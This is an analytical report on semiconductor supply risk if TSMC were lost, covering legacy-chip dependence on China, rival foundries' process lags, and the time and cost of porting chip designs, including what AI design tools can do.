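In a March 2025 essay for Project Syndicate, Campanella and Haigh accused the United States of neglecting legacy chips, the ones its economy mostly uses. These chips are made on mature nodes and go into cars, aircraft, fighter jets, medical devices and computers. The essay cites industry projections that by 2032 the United States will have only 10 percent of the world's capacity for legacy chips, about a third of its projected share for the newest chips. China is projected to have almost 40 percent of the legacy capacity, Taiwan 25 percent and Europe 3 percent.

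The Hoover Institution working group explained how a large market share could give China power over other countries. Subsidies let Chinese companies take business from established makers by selling below their prices, and over time the customers come to depend on China. Campanella and Haigh write that Beijing could then ban exports to halt the American economy or weaken American defences, and that its security services could hide back doors in the chips for spying or sabotage. Keeping the chips out would be hard, because most enter the United States inside finished products, which customs officers would have to take apart to find them.

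Beijing has shown that it will use this kind of pressure. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earth metals and magnets in response to American controls on technology, as Powers-Riggs and Bresnick note. The other steps in the argument are less certain. If China had 40 percent of capacity, 60 percent would remain in other countries, so a ban would not cut off every buyer. A ban would also hurt Chinese factories, which would lose their foreign customers. Campanella and Haigh cite no case of a back door in a Chinese chip. Still, Miller's example of unfinished cars shows that a ban could stop a production line without covering most chips.

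In *The Integrated Circuit and the Future of AI Leadership*, written for the defence website War on the Rocks, Kreps (2026) finds a different weakness in the same chips. Kreps, a Cornell professor and former Air Force officer, thinks "some of the bigger vulnerabilities" are in mature chips, which American policy has treated as secondary. Many weapons need old chips that nobody makes in quantity any more, so the military buys them on secondary markets, where counterfeit or tampered parts can get in. The problem is too little production anywhere, which a new American factory for the latest AI processors would not fix.

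### Where the three arguments conflict

Campanella and Haigh agree with alephnerd that cars and weapons mostly contain older chips. On the older-chips argument, the sceptics could be right about the newest chips and still be wrong that there is no security crisis, because the crisis could start with the older chips they plan to fall back on. The sceptics assume that factories outside Taiwan can meet the most important needs, but many of those factories are in China.

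The two sides are somewhat further apart than this suggests. Campanella and Haigh defend the subsidies for new American factories, and Kreps calls the newest chips a critical bottleneck for advanced AI. None of them would tell Washington to stop worrying about TSMC. But they object to the order of priorities, and there they disagree with Hsiao and Lin, for whom the newest chips are the ones that matter. The order has practical consequences, since money for packaging plants in Arizona does not produce microcontrollers for cars.

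The arguments also differ over who would be hurt and how to respond. Breckenfeld expected the loss of Taiwan to hurt China too, because everyone uses TSMC, and hoped this would restrain Beijing. In the AI argument, the harm falls mainly on the United States, and China may gain. An export ban on legacy chips would not involve Taiwan. The Hoover Institution group suggested extending export controls to machines for making 28 nm chips, to hold back China's growth in that market, whereas Campanella and Haigh think American controls have failed and may have sped up Chinese innovation.

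In a war over Taiwan, however, the quantity argument and the older-chips argument would reinforce each other. The 2032 projections give Taiwan 25 percent of legacy capacity and China 40 percent. Without Taiwan's share, China would have more than half of what is left, and the United States would depend on the 35 percent projected for other countries while fighting China, or at least while in a severe crisis with it. Rolling back to older chips would then mean relying on a part of the market where China is strongest.

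## How far other chipmakers trail TSMC

In December 2026, Samsung and Intel are either level with TSMC or at least three years behind it, depending on the measure. Both companies began volume production of 2 nm-class chips within months of TSMC. But TSMC's process fits about a third more transistors into the same area, and chip designers still have TSMC make most of their newest chips. SMIC is further behind. Rapidus, which Japanese companies founded in 2022 with government support to make 2 nm chips, has not started volume production.

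### Where each maker stands

In October 2025, TSMC told investors that volume production of its 2 nm process, N2, would begin that quarter, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Sales started slowly, with N2 making up 3 percent of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The share rose to 8 percent in the third quarter, according to Zhang Yaqi (2026) of the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. TSMC's total revenue that quarter was $46.7 billion, so N2 brought in less than $3.7 billion, roughly the revenue of Samsung's whole foundry business in the second quarter. N2 also reduced TSMC's profit margin, as Focus Taiwan reported in October.

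Intel has been producing chips on its 18A process since the second half of 2025. It uses 18A for the computing part of its Panther Lake laptop processors and for server processors with up to 288 cores, according to the Chinese technology site Kuai Keji (2026). On 18 November 2026, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said "we just signed the first customer" from outside the company, without naming it. According to Stan's *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (2026), the customer will use 18A-P, an improved version that entered risk production in June. Risk production means running small batches to prove that a process works. The Japanese chip designer Socionext had already said in August that it would use 18A-P, and Intel has not explained how the new deal differs. Reports also link Apple to the process, but neither company has confirmed a deal. Intel plans to use 18A-P in its own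 products by the end of the year, according to Park.

Samsung began making its own phone processors on its 2 nm process, SF2, in late 2025. Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract with Samsung for future chips that year. Nvidia and Qualcomm were reportedly considering moving a significant part of their 2 nm designs to Samsung despite its yield problems, according to American Affairs' *Solving America's Chip Manufacturing Crisis* (2025).

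By July 2026, Rapidus had a working 2 nm prototype and one factory in Hokkaido (James 2026, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*). It aimed to start production in 2027 and had about 60 potential customers, but none had committed to buying in volume. In December 2025, TechInsights identified a new SMIC process, N+3, in a Huawei phone processor. TechInsights classed N+3 as 5 nm but found it much less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

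The density figures below are in millions of transistors per square millimetre, for the densest logic cells that each process offers. TechInsights estimated them in early 2025, before any of the three processes was on sale.

| Maker | Newest process in volume production | Start | Density | Yield | Outside customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | N2 | Late 2025 | 313 | Not published | Apple and most other large chip designers |
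| Samsung | SF2 | Late 2025 | 231 | Not published; reports of problems in 2025 | Tesla, for future chips |
| Intel | 18A | Second half of 2025 | 238 | 70%, according to its chief executive | Socionext and one unnamed company, both for 18A-P |
| Rapidus | None; 2 nm prototype | Planned for 2027 | – | – | None committed to volume |
| SMIC | N+3 (5 nm class) | 2025 | Below TSMC's 5 nm | Not published | Huawei |

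### Intel 18A and TSMC N2, measure by measure

By name alone, Intel is slightly ahead, since "18A" stands for 18 ångströms, or 1.8 nm, against TSMC's 2 nm.

Measured by the date of first volume production, Intel and TSMC are about level. Intel started slightly earlier, and its chips reached shops well before TSMC's. But a company can lead on this measure by shipping a small number of chips early. Samsung started its 3 nm process in June 2022, about half a year before TSMC. According to American Affairs' *How Intel's Innovation Problem Became a National Security Crisis*, by 2024 Samsung was struggling at 3 nm and trying to skip ahead to 2 nm, which left TSMC in effect the only leading-edge foundry.

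Intel is much further behind TSMC when measured by density. N2 has 313 million transistors per square millimeter and 18A has 238 million, which makes N2 about 32 percent denser. That gap is larger than TSMC now gains in a full generation. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, expects N2's successor, A14, to raise chip density by close to 20 percent. TSMC advertises N2 as about 15 percent denser than its 3 nm process, which would put 3 nm at roughly 270 million, still ahead of 18A. TSMC started 3 nm production in late 2022, three years before Intel started 18A. The 3 nm estimate is rough because TSMC's percentages describe a mixture of logic, memory and other circuits. Density also matters less for processors designed for speed, which use larger, faster cells.

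Intel may be ahead on speed. Most chips carry power and signals through the same stack of wires above the transistors. Intel's 18A delivers power from underneath, which frees space for signal wires and reduces the voltage lost in the wiring. TSMC will first do this in A16, a variant of N2. Design & Reuse's *TSMC Completes Development of 1.6nm A16 Process; Mass Production Set for Q4* puts the start of A16 production in the fourth quarter of 2026, about a year after 18A. TechInsights expected 18A to be the fastest of the three 2 nm-class processes but left open how it would compare with N2 on power consumption. It based the speed ranking partly on the companies' own claims about earlier generations, so the ranking is weaker evidence than a test of finished chips.

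Yield is the hardest measure to compare. Rojas (2026) reports in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* that Tan said in November that 18A's yield was "now at 70%", but did not say which kind he meant. Functional yield counts the dies that pass basic electrical tests. Parametric yield counts only those that also meet speed and power targets, and it determines how many chips Intel can sell at a high price. In July, the Taiwanese news site TechNews (2026) passed on a rumour, attributed to the investment bank KeyBanc, that the yield was already 85 percent. Unless yields fell in the meantime, the two figures measure different things or one is wrong.

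Tan also did not say how large the chip was, so the 70 percent figure could describe a process that is ready for Nvidia's chips or one that is far from ready. If it refers to a die of one square centimetre, roughly the size of the computing part of a laptop processor, the process has about 0.36 defects per square centimetre by the formula for random defects. The largest AI processors cover about eight square centimetres, and only 6 percent of them would come out without a defect. If the figure refers to a die of four square centimetres, 49 percent of the largest processors would have no defects. Designers save many faulty AI processors by switching off the damaged parts, so the real losses would be smaller in both cases.

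TSMC does not publish an N2 yield that would settle the comparison with other chipmakers. The closest figure it publishes is for A14, where a 256-megabit memory test circuit, which is much smaller than a processor, has a yield of close to 90 percent.

N2 may be the wrong standard for the lag-and-rollback argument. TSMC earned 61 percent of its third-quarter wafer revenue from 3 nm and 5 nm chips, so most of what the world would lose is a generation or two older than N2. Intel's 18A is much denser than TSMC's 5 nm and nearly as dense as its 3 nm. Compared with the chips that TSMC's customers mostly buy today, the technology lag is small, as the sceptics claim.

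### SMIC's longer lag

SMIC's record is harder to follow because the company says little about its newest processes. It began making 14 nm chips in 2019. ASML has never been able to sell it an EUV machine because the Dutch government has not allowed the export, so SMIC uses older lithography machines and makes its finest patterns through repeated exposure and etching. Each repetition adds cost and another chance of a defect, so SMIC can make small features, but probably at lower yield.

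In July 2022, TechInsights identified a 7 nm SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine. The machines had reportedly been on sale since 2021, which puts SMIC about three years behind TSMC, whose 7 nm production began in 2018. SMIC's 5 nm-class chips appeared in late 2025, more than five years after TSMC started 5 nm production. McCallion's estimate of a four-year lag was therefore fair in 2022, and the lag has since grown.

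Some American writers find reassurance in China's lag, and most of that lag in technology would remain if the world lost TSMC. Samsung and Intel would then be the most advanced chipmakers, and both would still be about two generations ahead of SMIC by node name. But the lead over China in the number of advanced chips could shrink.

### How earlier estimates have aged

In 2023, the online critic of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that Samsung was about one generation behind TSMC and Intel about two. This was reasonable at the time, because TSMC had started 3 nm production while Intel's main process, Intel 7, resembled TSMC's 7 nm. Three years later, two generations is too high an estimate for Intel on every measure except perhaps density, where Intel's 18A process is still more than one recent TSMC generation behind.

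The claim that Intel was "several generations behind" is harder to defend. American Affairs was describing April 2024, when Intel made no 3 nm chips and ranked last of the three companies still producing advanced logic chips. The description fits only the older process that still produced most of Intel's chips. Since December 2023, Intel had also been selling processors made on its newer Intel 4 process, which was closer to TSMC's 5 nm generation. Intel's 18A process was in volume production less than two years after April 2024.

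Chi-hung Wei's figure of 45 nm for SMIC was already out of date in April 2022. By then, SMIC had been making 14 nm chips for more than two years, and its 7 nm chips were probably in use.

The last two estimates both put a rival further behind TSMC than it was. Launch announcements tend to make rivals look closer than they are, as Samsung's did for its 3 nm process. A government planning for the loss of TSMC would learn more from measured density and the number of working chips that outside customers receive than from such estimates or announcements.

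### Why lags open and close

Intel led the industry until its 10 nm process. It planned to sell 10 nm chips in 2016 but did not ship them in large numbers until 2019. Bob Swan, then its chief executive, blamed an overambitious target. Intel had tried to pack transistors 2.7 times as densely as in its 14 nm process, in a single step. EUV machines were not yet ready for production, so Intel had to use repeated exposures, as SMIC does now. TSMC took smaller steps and was making 7 nm chips by 2018. In 2020 Intel admitted that its next process was late too, with yields about a year behind plan.

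The technical failure coincided with a loss of volume, which made the failure harder to fix. A leading-edge factory of efficient size costs $20 billion to $30 billion, according to American Affairs, and has to run around the clock to recover that cost. Large factories also cope better with breakdowns because they can keep a spare EUV machine at little extra cost per wafer. If a small factory has only a few of these machines and one stops, the whole line slows down. Engineers learn by processing wafers, so the company that makes the most chips usually improves its yields fastest.

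Intel once had the advantage of high volume. In the third quarter of 2014 it produced a record 100 million processors for PCs and servers. By 2023 it was selling perhaps 190 million to 230 million a year, too few to fill one efficient factory, which could make about 262 million a year by processing 100,000 wafers a month. Intel had turned down Apple's request to make a chip for the iPhone and cancelled an early AI chip project, and the volume from both markets later went to foundries such as TSMC. Intel opened its factories to outside customers in 2013, but few came and costs were high. It closed that business in 2018, during the delays to its 10 nm process.

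Some companies that fall behind never catch up. GlobalFoundries, which took over AMD's factories and later IBM's, stopped at 12 nm and left the market for the most advanced logic chips. Intel had enough money and political support to try again. Pat Gelsinger, who became chief executive in 2021, promised five improved processes in four years and planned to invest $100 billion in factories through 2027. Meanwhile, Intel sent its most complex designs to TSMC, which by April 2024 made about 30 percent of the silicon in Intel's products. This kept Intel's products competitive but gave a rival the production volume that Intel's own factories needed.

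Intel's dependence on TSMC was also uncomfortable. In 2021 Gelsinger called Taiwan "not a stable place", and TSMC reportedly withdrew a 40 percent discount it had been giving Intel. Gelsinger left in December 2024, before any 18A chips went on sale, and Tan has said that the process's yields were very poor when he took over. In July 2026, Shilov (2026) wrote in *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* that one of the problems, yields that varied from wafer to wafer, had apparently been fixed. Intel needed about nine years after missing its 2016 date for 10 nm to develop a process that competes with TSMC's newest.

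TSMC has also become easier to catch. The industry used to introduce a new generation about every two years, but TSMC started 5 nm production in 2020, 3 nm in late 2022 and 2 nm in late 2025, and it has scheduled A14 for 2028. A rival one generation behind therefore has about three years to catch up before TSMC moves on, and each new generation brings a smaller gain than it once did. But because of the same slowdown, being one generation behind now means a longer delay than it did in 2015.

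Intel's next process, 14A, is another gamble on new equipment, ASML's High-NA EUV machines, which can print finer patterns. TSMC plans to wait until 2030 to use them. Wei told investors on the October earnings call that waiting was no disadvantage, because the machines would by then be mature and cheap enough for volume production (Zhang 2026). The early signs for 14A are good. Intel's finance chief said that defects were falling faster than expected and that the company had not seen such progress since its 22 nm process, Tom's Hardware reports. But he was speaking to investors, and Intel's early plans for 10 nm had also looked good.

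### Catching up without TSMC

If a war closed TSMC's Taiwanese factories, Samsung and Intel could keep running their 2 nm processes, because their own engineers developed them. They buy EUV machines from ASML and do not need TSMC's staff to operate them. But Intel would lose TSMC as a supplier and have to make more of its own products just as TSMC's other customers were asking it for capacity.

Yields on these processes would probably improve faster than they do now. Samsung and Intel have struggled partly because they have too few customers, and in a war nearly every chip designer in the world would turn to them. Making more wafers would give them more practice and revenue. Some of TSMC's engineers might also escape and join them, as Khan expected.

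Know-how already moves between companies in peacetime. Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, is licensing Intel's 14A process. Tesla has hired Gary Jiang, who worked at Intel for 17 years and led the start-up of billion-dollar factories (Shilov, 2026, *Tesla hires 17-year Intel veteran responsible for billion-dollar fab startups*).

Developing a new process generation or establishing a new chipmaker would take much longer. On the July call, Wei said that developing a process such as A14, building the capacity and reaching high-volume production now takes five to seven years. He was defending TSMC against competitors, but Rapidus's experience supports him. Rapidus licensed its 2 nm technology from IBM and has the Japanese government's backing, but it will have taken five years to reach volume production even if it meets its 2027 deadline.

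Toolmakers might cut back on research if they lost TSMC, one of their largest customers, which planned to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026. But they could sell the machines meant for TSMC to Samsung and Intel, if they could still get the chips needed to build them.

Without TSMC, the world could regain N2's density through Intel's planned 14A process. Intel says 14A will fit about 30 percent more transistors into the same area than 18A, which would put it at about 310 million per square millimetre, almost the same as N2. In November 2026, Intel released version 0.9 of the 14A design kit, which lets customers begin designing products. Since a cutting-edge design takes a year or longer, outside customers are unlikely to have 14A chips before 2028, more than two years after TSMC began making N2.

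## What it takes to move a chip design to another process

If TSMC stopped production, its customers would have to port their designs before Samsung or Intel could make them. A fairly simple chip might move to an established process in about half a year, if the new factory had spare capacity. A large AI processor would probably take more than a year. Ben Thompson of Stratechery says it takes years to get a chip working on a new process.

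### What carries over and what engineers must redo

A port can keep the chip's logical description, which engineers write as register-transfer-level (RTL) code that specifies what the chip does at each tick of its clock. Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026) write in *The EDA Primer* that most of the engineering hours in a new design go into writing and checking this code, and that checking alone can take up to 70 percent of a project's effort. Software translates the existing code into a network of logic gates from the new foundry's cell library. Another program can then prove that the network does the same thing as the code, so engineers don't have to repeat every functional test. Software written for the old chip should also run on the new one.

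The code does depend on one feature of the old process, its speed. Signals have to get through the slowest chain of gates on the chip between one clock tick and the next. At 5 GHz, they have 0.2 nanoseconds. If the new process has slower transistors, the designers must either run the chip at a lower speed or rewrite the code for that chain and check it again.

Moving a design to another process means redoing almost everything below the code. Wong and colleagues describe replacing the cell library as the first step and the one that causes the most rework. A library for TSMC's N2 process contains tens of thousands of cells. Most designers get their library from the foundry or a vendor, but the largest designers also draw some of their own cells, which can improve a chip by as much as 15 percent over the standard ones. When they port a design, they have to redraw those cells or give up the gain.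 Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said that porting the company's 2,500 to 3,000 cells used to take eight people about ten months, according to PC Gamer's *Not that we should be at all surprised but Nvidia leans on*.

A new library may also offer fewer kinds of transistor. Designers mix transistors that switch on at different voltages, because the ones that switch on at a low voltage are fast but leak power. Intel's first version of 18A had four kinds and TSMC's modern processes have six or more, so a design tuned for TSMC would lose some efficiency if moved to 18A. Wong and colleagues say 18A-P fixes this, which may be one reason Intel's first outside customers chose it.

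Memory blocks are easier to replace, because each process comes with a program that generates them. Analog circuits, such as those that send data off the chip at high speed, are harder. They work with continuously varying voltages and depend on the exact electrical behaviour of the transistors, so engineers have to redesign them or buy new ones. In most large chips, licensed blocks make up 70 to 80 percent of the code. Vendors need several months to adapt their blocks to a new process, and a port cannot finish until the last block is ready. Olofsson (2014), a chip designer, put the price of the most advanced processor cores and high-speed connections at more than $1 million each.

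The next step is a new layout. Harvard Edge's *Week 12* (2024), a set of university course notes, gives a timeline of days for translating code into gates and weeks to months for physical design. The layout must follow the foundry's rules, and the rule manuals for advanced processes can exceed 1,000 pages.

After tape-out, the foundry makes new masks, which cost tens of millions of dollars for an advanced process, and the first wafers take two to three months. The first version of a chip rarely goes into production, and a major revision usually needs another set of masks and adds months. In a 2024 industry survey cited in *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang 2026), only 14 percent of chip projects had working silicon at the first attempt, and 75 percent ran late. Ports should do better because their logic has already worked once, but their new analog circuits and timing can still fail.

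Finally, the chips go through stress tests, which usually last three to seven days but can take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, for chips used in cars and aircraft. Customers also have to approve the new version in their own products. Some want it to reproduce the old chip's faults exactly, because their systems rely on those faults.

| Part of the work | In a port | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Logic code and its checks | Mostly reused | Saves months |
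| Cell library | New; custom cells redrawn | Ten months for eight Nvidia engineers, by hand |
| Licensed and analog circuits | Replaced or redesigned | Several months if no version exists |
| Layout, timing and final checks | Redone | Weeks to months |
| Masks and first wafers | New | Two to five months |
| Debugging | Redone | Months for each major revision |
| Stress tests | Redone | Three days to six weeks |

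Some of these steps overlap, so adding up the times would overstate the total. But the table leaves out the time it takes a customer to get access to a process. Foundries release their design kits only under confidentiality agreements, and a kit for a new process matures slowly. Intel gave early customers version 0.3 of the 18A kit in September 2022, released version 1.0 in July 2024, and launched its own first 18A processors in January 2026. Thompson's estimate of "years" is therefore realistic for a process as new as 18A. On an older process, the kit and most of the licensed blocks already exist.

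### Remaking a 2017 phone chip

Ning, Tziantzioulis and Wentzlaff, in *Supply Chain Aware Computer Architecture*, built a model in 2023 of how long a chip takes to reach the market:

time to market = design + tape-out + fabrication + packaging

In their model, the tape-out stage covers the whole physical design. Its length depends on the number of unique transistors, meaning those that engineers have to lay out and check for the first time, so 16 copies of the same core count as one. Each transistor also takes more work on a newer process because the design rules are more complicated.

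Fabrication time has three parts:

fabrication = (wafers ahead ÷ production rate) + (own wafers ÷ production rate) + processing time

The first term is the queue, the second is the time the factory needs to start all the customer's wafers, and the third is the time one batch spends in the factory. That last term ranges from 12 weeks on older processes to 20 weeks at 5 nm. Packaging adds at least six weeks.

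Ning and colleagues use Apple's A11 as an example, a chip alephnerd named as roughly good enough for the more advanced weapons. TSMC made it for Apple at 10 nm, with 4.3 billion transistors on 88 square millimetres. By 2022 TSMC reported no revenue from 10 nm, so Ning and colleagues asked how long it would take to make 10 million A11s on another process. They estimated that about 514 million of the transistors were unique and assumed that vendors could supply the rest as pre-verified blocks for any process. They also assumed a team of 100 layout engineers and no queue.

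The fastest choice was 28 nm, a process already more than ten years old. At 14 nm, the chip would need about a third as many wafers, but the layout would take longer. Ning and colleagues give tape-out times of 4 weeks at 14 nm and 11.5 weeks at 7 nm for another die, which has 523 million unique transistors. The work grows further at 5 nm, where a single sorting circuit of 46 million transistors would add 3.5 weeks.

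The oldest processes were slow for the opposite reason. At 250 nm, only 43 A11s would fit on a wafer, and about half would work. Each would cover more than 1,000 square millimetres, too large for any factory to print in one piece, because a lithography machine can expose only 26 by 33 mm at once.

A rough calculation from these inputs gives 20 to 24 weeks at 28 nm and about 30 to 37 weeks at 7 nm. At 28 nm, the A11 would need about 160,000 wafers, and the factory could start them all in two weeks at the assumed rate of 350,000 a month. The other 18 weeks or more are processing, packaging and a short tape-out. Ning and colleagues warn that nobody outside the industry can check the absolute numbers, so their comparison between processes is more reliable than either total.

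According to their abstract, using an older process can "decrease time-to-market by 73%-116%" compared with the most advanced ones. No duration can fall by more than 100 percent, and these figures do not appear in the results. They would make sense as the extra time the advanced processes take. The older process would then save 42 to 54 percent of the time, which is still a large advantage and fits the estimates for 28 and 7 nm.

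This result helps the sceptics' case. Half a year is short compared with the years it takes to build a new factory, and the result is for the kind of chip they think is sufficient. But it depends on assumptions that would fail if the world lost TSMC.

Ning and colleagues estimated the production rate from TSMC's earnings, so their 28 nm figure describes a factory that would no longer be available. In a factory that can process 50,000 wafers a month, the same order would take more than three months to start. If that factory already had 200,000 wafers on order, the wait would be four months longer. Losing TSMC would lengthen the queue because customers would place more orders with the remaining factories while the world's production rate fell. The actual length of the queues would depend on capacity outside Taiwan.

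Ning and colleagues use a "Chip Agility Score" to measure how little a chip's delivery slows when factory output drops. In their model, even a one-week queue lowered the best possible score for the A11 at 7 nm by 37 percent.

They also cover only how soon the chip arrives, not how well it works. Apple's 28 nm phone processor, the A7 of 2013, held about a billion transistors on 102 square millimetres. At that density, an A11 would cover roughly 440 square millimetres, five times its original size. A chip that size might be acceptable in a missile or a ground station, but hardly in a phone.

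Preparing a chip design for two processes in advance would give some protection against losing access to one of them. For a simple microcontroller of the kind found in cars, Ning and colleagues found that splitting production of a billion chips between 28 and 40 nm was 8 percent faster than using the cheapest single process and cost only 1.6 percent more. The chip has few transistors, so a second tape-out costs little compared with making a billion chips. A second tape-out would be a much larger share of the cost of a large processor.

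### What a design costs

Most published estimates of design cost come from one consulting firm, International Business Strategies (IBS). Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost* reports a 2018 IBS estimate of $542.2 million for a 5 nm chip. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports a later IBS estimate for a fairly large 2 nm chip. The parts supplier VBsemi lists $249 million at 7 nm, $449 million at 5 nm, $581 million at 3 nm and $724 million at 2 nm. These figures probably also come from IBS, since the last one nearly matches its 2 nm estimate. If so, IBS has cut its 5 nm estimate by about a sixth since 2018.

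Many people in the industry think these numbers are far too high. Semiconductor Engineering points out that if a 5 nm chip really cost $542 million, only two or three companies' chips would exist. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* calls chip design expensive but "nowhere close" to similar charts from IDC and McKinsey. The gap exists mainly because companies reuse earlier design work. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* reports that IBS assumed a company designing everything from scratch. An older article carried by Design & Reuse compared projections of up to $300 million for a leading-edge chip with real costs of $20 million to $50 million for companies with plenty of reusable blocks.

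A port reuses most of the original design, so it should cost much less than a new one. The IBS estimate for a 2 nm design includes $314 million for software and $154 million for verification. Nearly all of the software and much of the verification would carry over. The remaining $257 million or so includes the architecture, which would also carry over. So even if the IBS estimate were right, a port to a 2 nm process would probably cost less than $300 million, and a port to an older process would cost even less.

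*Epiphany-V* (Olofsson, 2016) is the strongest evidence that chip design can be cheap. It describes a chip with 4.5 billion transistors, slightly more than the A11. Olofsson's company, Adapteva, designed the chip for TSMC's 16 nm process with money from DARPA, the American military's research agency. The project took less than a year and about 5,100 hours of work by five people, with Olofsson working 4,100 of those hours. He estimated the cost at a hundredth of the industry norm.

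Epiphany-V was unusually easy to lay out because it consists of 1,024 copies of one small processor. That works out at about 4.5 million transistors per copy, and Olofsson's team laid out the processor only once. Olofsson wrote his report just after the chip went to the factory, so he could not yet say how well it worked. But the comparison supports Ning and colleagues' idea that the number of unique transistors determines the work. AI processors also repeat the same blocks many times, which should make them easier to port than their size suggests.

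Their other chips will be harder to move. AMD's MI455X, an AI accelerator, has 320 billion transistors on 12 logic dies made on TSMC's 2 nm and 3 nm processes. The dies are stacked and joined with high-bandwidth memory. To move the MI455X, AMD would have to port each kind of die, replace the fast data links and have another company reproduce the packaging.

For Nvidia or Apple, moving a design to another process costs little compared with the sales they would lose without chips, so the sceptics are right that the expense is limited. The cost matters more for chips that sell in small numbers. A $20 million mask set adds $2 to the cost of each chip if a company makes 10 million of them, and $2,000 if it makes 10,000. Masks for older processes are much cheaper, but for specialised chips in weapons and medical equipment, their cost is still spread over few units.

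### Moves that companies have made by choice

A rollback would move designs to older processes, which companies rarely do. The best-known case is Intel's Rocket Lake. Intel designed a new processor core for its 10 nm process and first sold it in laptops in 2019. The process was not ready for fast desktop chips, so Intel remade the core at 14 nm and started selling Rocket Lake in March 2021.

Rocket Lake worked, but the older process made the core much larger. The top model had eight cores, two fewer than the previous 14 nm chip, yet its die was about a third bigger (276 square millimetres against 206). Intel claimed that each core did up to 19 percent more work per clock cycle, but the chip used a lot of power, and its ten-core predecessor often beat it in tasks that kept every core busy. The 14 nm desktop chip came out a year and a half after the core's first 10 nm product, even though Intel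 owned both processes and knew the older one extremely well.

Qualcomm made a faster move in 2022. In November 2021 it had announced the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, a phone processor that Samsung made at 4 nm. In May 2022 it announced the 8+ Gen 1, nearly the same design made by TSMC, also at "4 nm". Qualcomm said the new version ran about 10 percent faster and could use up to 30 percent less power at the same speed. Fabrication and packaging alone take four or five months, so Qualcomm must have begun the port well before the first version went on sale. The chip improved this much because TSMC's process was better than Samsung's. Customers who had to leave TSMC for Samsung would be moving in the opposite direction, though Samsung's processes may have improved since.

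Nvidia changed foundries between generations instead of moving an existing design. Samsung made most of Nvidia's gaming processors from 2020, on an 8 nm process, and TSMC made the next generation, which went on sale in October 2022. Nvidia's engineers therefore had two years to design new chips for TSMC, and the company went on selling the Samsung ones alongside them. The switch does show that Nvidia can work with both foundries, as Jensen Huang told investors. In 2016 Nvidia used both for one generation, with TSMC producing the larger gaming chips at 16 nm and Samsung producing a smaller one at 14 nm.

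The sceptics' best case is Apple's A9 phone processor, which Samsung and TSMC both made in 2015, Samsung at 14 nm and TSMC at 16 nm. Samsung's version measured 96 square millimetres and TSMC's about 105. When customers worried that one version drained the battery faster, Apple said battery life differed by 2 to 3 percent in normal use. Two foundries can therefore make a complicated chip at once with almost no difference for the user. But Apple planned both versions from the start and paid for two layouts and two sets of masks. It went back to TSMC alone the next year and has not used a second foundry for its phone processors since.

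AMD had also prepared before it lost a supplier. When GlobalFoundries gave up on 7 nm, AMD had already taped out several 7 nm chips at TSMC. It moved its GlobalFoundries 7 nm work there and was selling 7 nm chips by 2019. GlobalFoundries bore most of the cost. *Understanding Interactions Between Chip Architecture and Uncertainties in Semiconductor Supply and Demand* (Kanungo, Mubarik and colleagues, 2023) puts its loss from AMD's departure at about $4.3 billion.

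Other companies have moved designs forward to get smaller, cheaper chips. Ning and colleagues mention the Cell processor in Sony's PlayStation 3, which went from 90 to 65 and then 45 nm, and Nvidia's Tegra X1 in the Nintendo Switch, which went from 20 to 16 nm. Both consoles kept their names, so owners could hardly tell that the chips had changed.

In nearly all these cases, a company chose when to move, and the new process was at least as good as the old one. The exception, Rocket Lake, had the most disappointing result. American export controls forced Huawei to move by cutting it off from TSMC. If TSMC's other customers were ever forced to move, most would also start without a second version of their designs ready.

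### How much AI tools could shorten a port

AI has already made one part of porting much faster. Dally said in 2026 that NVCell, a program Nvidia trained through trial and error, can port the company's cell library overnight on a single graphics processor, a job that by his count used to take 80 person-months. Wong and colleagues call this step the most disruptive, but most of a port still comes after it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*, Dally also said that Nvidia was "a long way" from AI that designs chips without human input and that verification was the slowest stage.

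Synopsys, one of the three main suppliers of chip-design software, has promoted a method for moving whole designs that it calls silicon remastering. The company claims that its AI adapts an existing chip to another process in weeks instead of months. It mentions a trial that moved a design from 14 to 10 nm "with excellent results", but gives no figures for speed, size or power. Aart de Geus, the chief executive at the time, wanted to move chips from crowded older lines to idle ones at 12 to 16 nm. After the loss of Taiwan, makers of older chips could use the method to move to newer factories elsewhere, but they would have to compete for those factories with companies coming back from 3 and 5 nm.

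The tools now cover most of the design process. In March 2026, Siemens launched an agent that coordinates work from writing code to placing cells, designing analog circuits and making the final physical checks, according to its *Self verifying EDA AI agents* (2026). In July, Synopsys announced a verification agent that could produce checked code up to 50 times faster, according to *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* (Burke, 2026). Cadence, the third large supplier, said one checking task fell from five weeks to less than a day.

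Wang warns against treating such figures as time saved on a whole chip, since each covers one task chosen by the seller. Wang's hypothetical timetable for a custom chip, from specification to tested silicon, allots 15 percent of the time to writing the code, 35 percent to verification, 20 percent to physical design, 20 percent to manufacturing and 10 percent to testing the finished silicon. With assumed speed-ups for each stage, AI shortens the whole project by 14 percent in the cautious scenario, 32 percent in the middle one and 50 percent in the most optimistic.

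The gain from AI is smaller for a port, which already skips most of the first two stages, where Wang assumes the greatest speed-ups and where the largest claims apply. The remaining work is physical design, manufacturing and testing, which take up half the original timetable. Wang's middle assumptions shorten that half by about an eighth, and the optimistic ones by a little over a quarter, before any allowance for the extra work of managing the tools. Even if AI cut physical design time to zero, 60 percent of the port's time would remain. Wang made these shares up for illustration, and NVCell suggests that the assumed speed-ups for physical design may be too low, but better design software cannot move a wafer through a factory much faster.

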